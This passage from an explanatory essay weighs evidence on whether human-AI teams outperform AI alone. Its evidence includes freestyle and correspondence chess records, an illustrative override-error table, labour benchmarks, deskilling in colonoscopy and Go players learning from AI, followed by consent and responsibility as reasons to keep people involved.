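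### When engines caught up

Later tournaments had more engines playing alone, which makes them more informative:

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | Sixth freestyle tournament, open stage | An engine came first, and engines took five of the ten places in the final |
| June 2007 | Final of the same tournament | Centaurs took the top four places, and the engine that had won the open stage came sixth |
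| Early 2014 | Freestyle Battle, after 18 of 29 rounds | Centaurs led engines 53.5 to 42.5 |
| 2017 | Ultimate Challenge | Engines and centaurs had similar results at the top, and about 89% of games were draws |

Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that about half the entrants in the open stage of the 2007 freestyle tournament let their engines play automatically. Engines also won half the places in the final, so human help gave no visible advantage.

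The final went better for centaurs, partly because they knew whom they would face. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) describes how one team led the winning engine, which ran on 32 processors, into a risky opening and then played moves that were not in its opening book. The engine kept playing quickly and did not detect the decisive attack in time. But the evidence from the final is less clear than the table suggests, because one of the top four played only two of its nine games as a centaur, and the winner, Vasik Rajlich, had written one of the strongest engines.

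Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of the moves instead of the results. Regan used a later engine to judge games from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and from computer events of the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with the later engine's moves, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the freestyle games included some by engines playing alone, and many of the computer games allowed more time.

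The best direct comparison comes from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), which reports 96 games between centaurs and engines. Centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13. If each decisive game had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in ten. Centaurs also played White, which moves first, more often than Black. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%.

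Nickel concludes that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening. They had no advantage against Cryptic, an engine running on unusually powerful computers, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. The engines also had some human help, because people prepared their opening books.

By 2017, the difference between centaurs (human-engine teams) and engines alone was too small to measure. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, an analysis posted on a chess forum, the participant Ozymandias estimated the players' ratings after 20 rounds. Among players with at least 18 games, two engines had the highest ratings, 2600 and 2594, followed by four centaurs with ratings from 2578 to 2589. Chance could easily produce gaps of this size in 20 games. The records also mislabelled some centaurs as engines and some engines as centaurs.

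In a later discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought centaurs played slightly better but called the difference negligible. Another participant, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that most wins came from errors in opening books or from weak opponents. With so many draws, a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could decide a player's final place.

### Correspondence chess

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to consider a move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes one of his own games, in which engines of the time rated a move that kept an extra pawn highest, but it led to an endgame that his opponent could hold by blocking the position. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion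 with a new opening move that he had thought of himself and checked with a computer.

Edwards writes that engines based on neural networks have since made such wins very rare. He won the world championship that ran from 2020 to 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, but one win came from an opponent's clerical error. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from Edwards's two wins and those forfeits, there was one ordinary win in 120 games.

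In the next championship final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws (Uski 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). The following final began in December 2024, and by August 2026 players had finished 54% of its games, all draws (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

If an engine never makes a losing mistake, a human partner has nothing to correct and a careful one does no harm, so these draws do not show that people make engines worse. People might still help in harder positions. A contributor to Uski's discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* describes an experimental correspondence tournament that starts from the kind of openings used in engine contests, because otherwise every game would be a draw.

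The records suggest that human help added little by 2014 in games lasting a few hours, and nothing measurable by 2017. In correspondence chess, the benefit lasted until around 2020. There is much less evidence for Nielsen's stronger claim that anything a person does now makes an engine play worse, because these tournaments did not compare a current engine alone with the same engine working with a human.

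### The case that complementarity is a passing stage

As an AI improves, a person who is good at spotting its mistakes can start to lower overall accuracy, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose someone corrects 80% of the AI's wrong answers but also replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Team's accuracy |
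|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 40 | 92.0% |
| 94% | 48 | 47 | 94.1% |
| 98% | 16 | 49 | 94.7% |

With the best AI, the person would have to mistakenly override less than 1.7% of its right answers, down from 5%, to avoid making the results worse. Nielsen argues that AI overtakes average workers first, so most people start to lower its performance while a few exceptional ones can still improve it. The trials in which language models outscored the doctors using them fit this argument.

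The human contribution may also stop being worth the time it takes, even if it still improves accuracy. In Nielsen's example, half an hour of a person's work raises an AI's accuracy from 95% to 96%, and he thinks an organisation should automate the task in that case.

AI is also improving quickly at whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the index. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026).

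The index measures AI working alone, so it can't show whether a professional working with Fable 5.2 would do better than either alone. The professional's work was still judged better on most projects, so a person could still improve the results. A client who used the AI alone would also have to work out which of its projects had failed. But if scores keep rising, fewer projects will need a person to fix them.

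### The case that people keep contributing what AI lacks

Chess is an unusually bad setting for a human partner because both players can see the whole board, the rules fix the goal, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. By contrast, a doctor may know something the patient has told nobody else, and a client may not know what they want until they see a draft.

Even in chess, people often helped by using information that was not on the board. Cramton and Stephen considered which openings their opponent usually played, and inferred from how long he took to move that he was not fully prepared. The team that beat the 32-processor engine in 2007 also chose an opening to suit a particular opponent.

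People can keep a role if they have private information that the AI never gets, even in the model where automation is otherwise the better choice. But, as with doctors' notes, they may only need to supply the information, not make the decision.

People also decide what the AI should do. Nielsen distinguishes agency, such as deciding which video to make, from judgment about how to make it. He expects judgment to lose its value first. Agency is a contribution too, but complementarity scores usually don't measure it, just as accuracy scores in forecasting don't measure the choice of question.

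There is some evidence that AI still needs direction in software development. According to Decrypt ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that month that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

That figure does not show complementarity, because it doesn't compare the finished code with what people or AI would have produced alone. It also doesn't show how much people improved the code, since steering could mean a one-sentence request or the correction of a serious mistake. It suggests that the AI could not yet do most of this work unattended, but not whether people will still be needed when the models improve.

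The argument that people make different errors from AI is less secure, because a second AI may also make different errors from the first. In a 2014 chess game, a centaur (a player assisted by engines) missed a winning attack after several engines had rated the position as a draw. His opponent noticed the danger because a different engine, Komodo, was analysing the right move. In later tests, Stockfish found the move in three minutes, while Houdini took 80 minutes. A person comparing engines could have caught the mistake, but so could software that ran them all. A human partner therefore has to add something that a second AI would not, at a reasonable cost.

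### The case that it depends on how fast people learn

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* predicts automation, but it would come later if people got better at using AI. In freestyle chess, experience with engines seems to have helped. Nickel wrote in 2014 that grandmasters had done poorly in the early tournaments because they knew little about computers, but had since learned a lot. Yet centaurs lost their measurable advantage over the next few years, so learning may only delay automation in a closed game like chess.

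Working with AI can also make people less skilled. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

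The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study also does not show whether the effect lasts.

A loss of skill can also make AI look more useful. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. If they found them in 28.4% before they began to use AI, it adds 1.6 percentage points. If their rate without AI then falls to 22.4%, the measured gain rises to 7.6 points, although patients are no better off. Researchers who measure a team's advantage should therefore also compare the team's results with how well people did before they began to use AI.

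Professional players of the board game Go improved after AI overtook them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Play improved markedly after AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were more often good. Other changes in training could have contributed, but the timing suggests that players learned from AI.

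One likely reason for the difference is how people used the AI. Go players could study its moves between games but had to play without it, while the endoscopists had help during the examination. A Go program can also show a player a better move for every mistake, whereas a doctor may never learn about a growth they missed. Organisations could copy some of the Go players' conditions by having staff regularly work without AI and then compare their answers with the AI's and the correct ones.

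Neither study tested human-AI teams. The best Go programs are still far stronger than professional players, so people can learn a lot from an AI without being able to improve its decisions.

### Reasons to involve people apart from performance

People still play chess although engines play it better. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* points out that chess is more popular than ever, and Tani reports that entries for the preliminary stage of the correspondence world championship rose 23% in 2026. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines* argues more generally that a task may be worth doing even if a machine can do it, and that people need to learn which tasks to delegate if they want to live well.

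Consent is another reason. Even if an AI can predict the results of an operation better than any doctor or patient, the patient still has the right to refuse the operation. A hospital can let the AI estimate the risks and leave the choice to the patient, which respects that right without making the estimate less accurate.

Responsibility is more complicated because a doctor who must answer for a diagnosis will usually expect to be able to change it. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the doctor overrides it as often as the person in the earlier table, giving the doctor the final say would cause 33 extra errors in 1,000 cases. A hospital might still accept those errors so that a person is responsible for each diagnosis, or it might let the doctor override the AI only for a stated reason, such as a symptom missing from the record.
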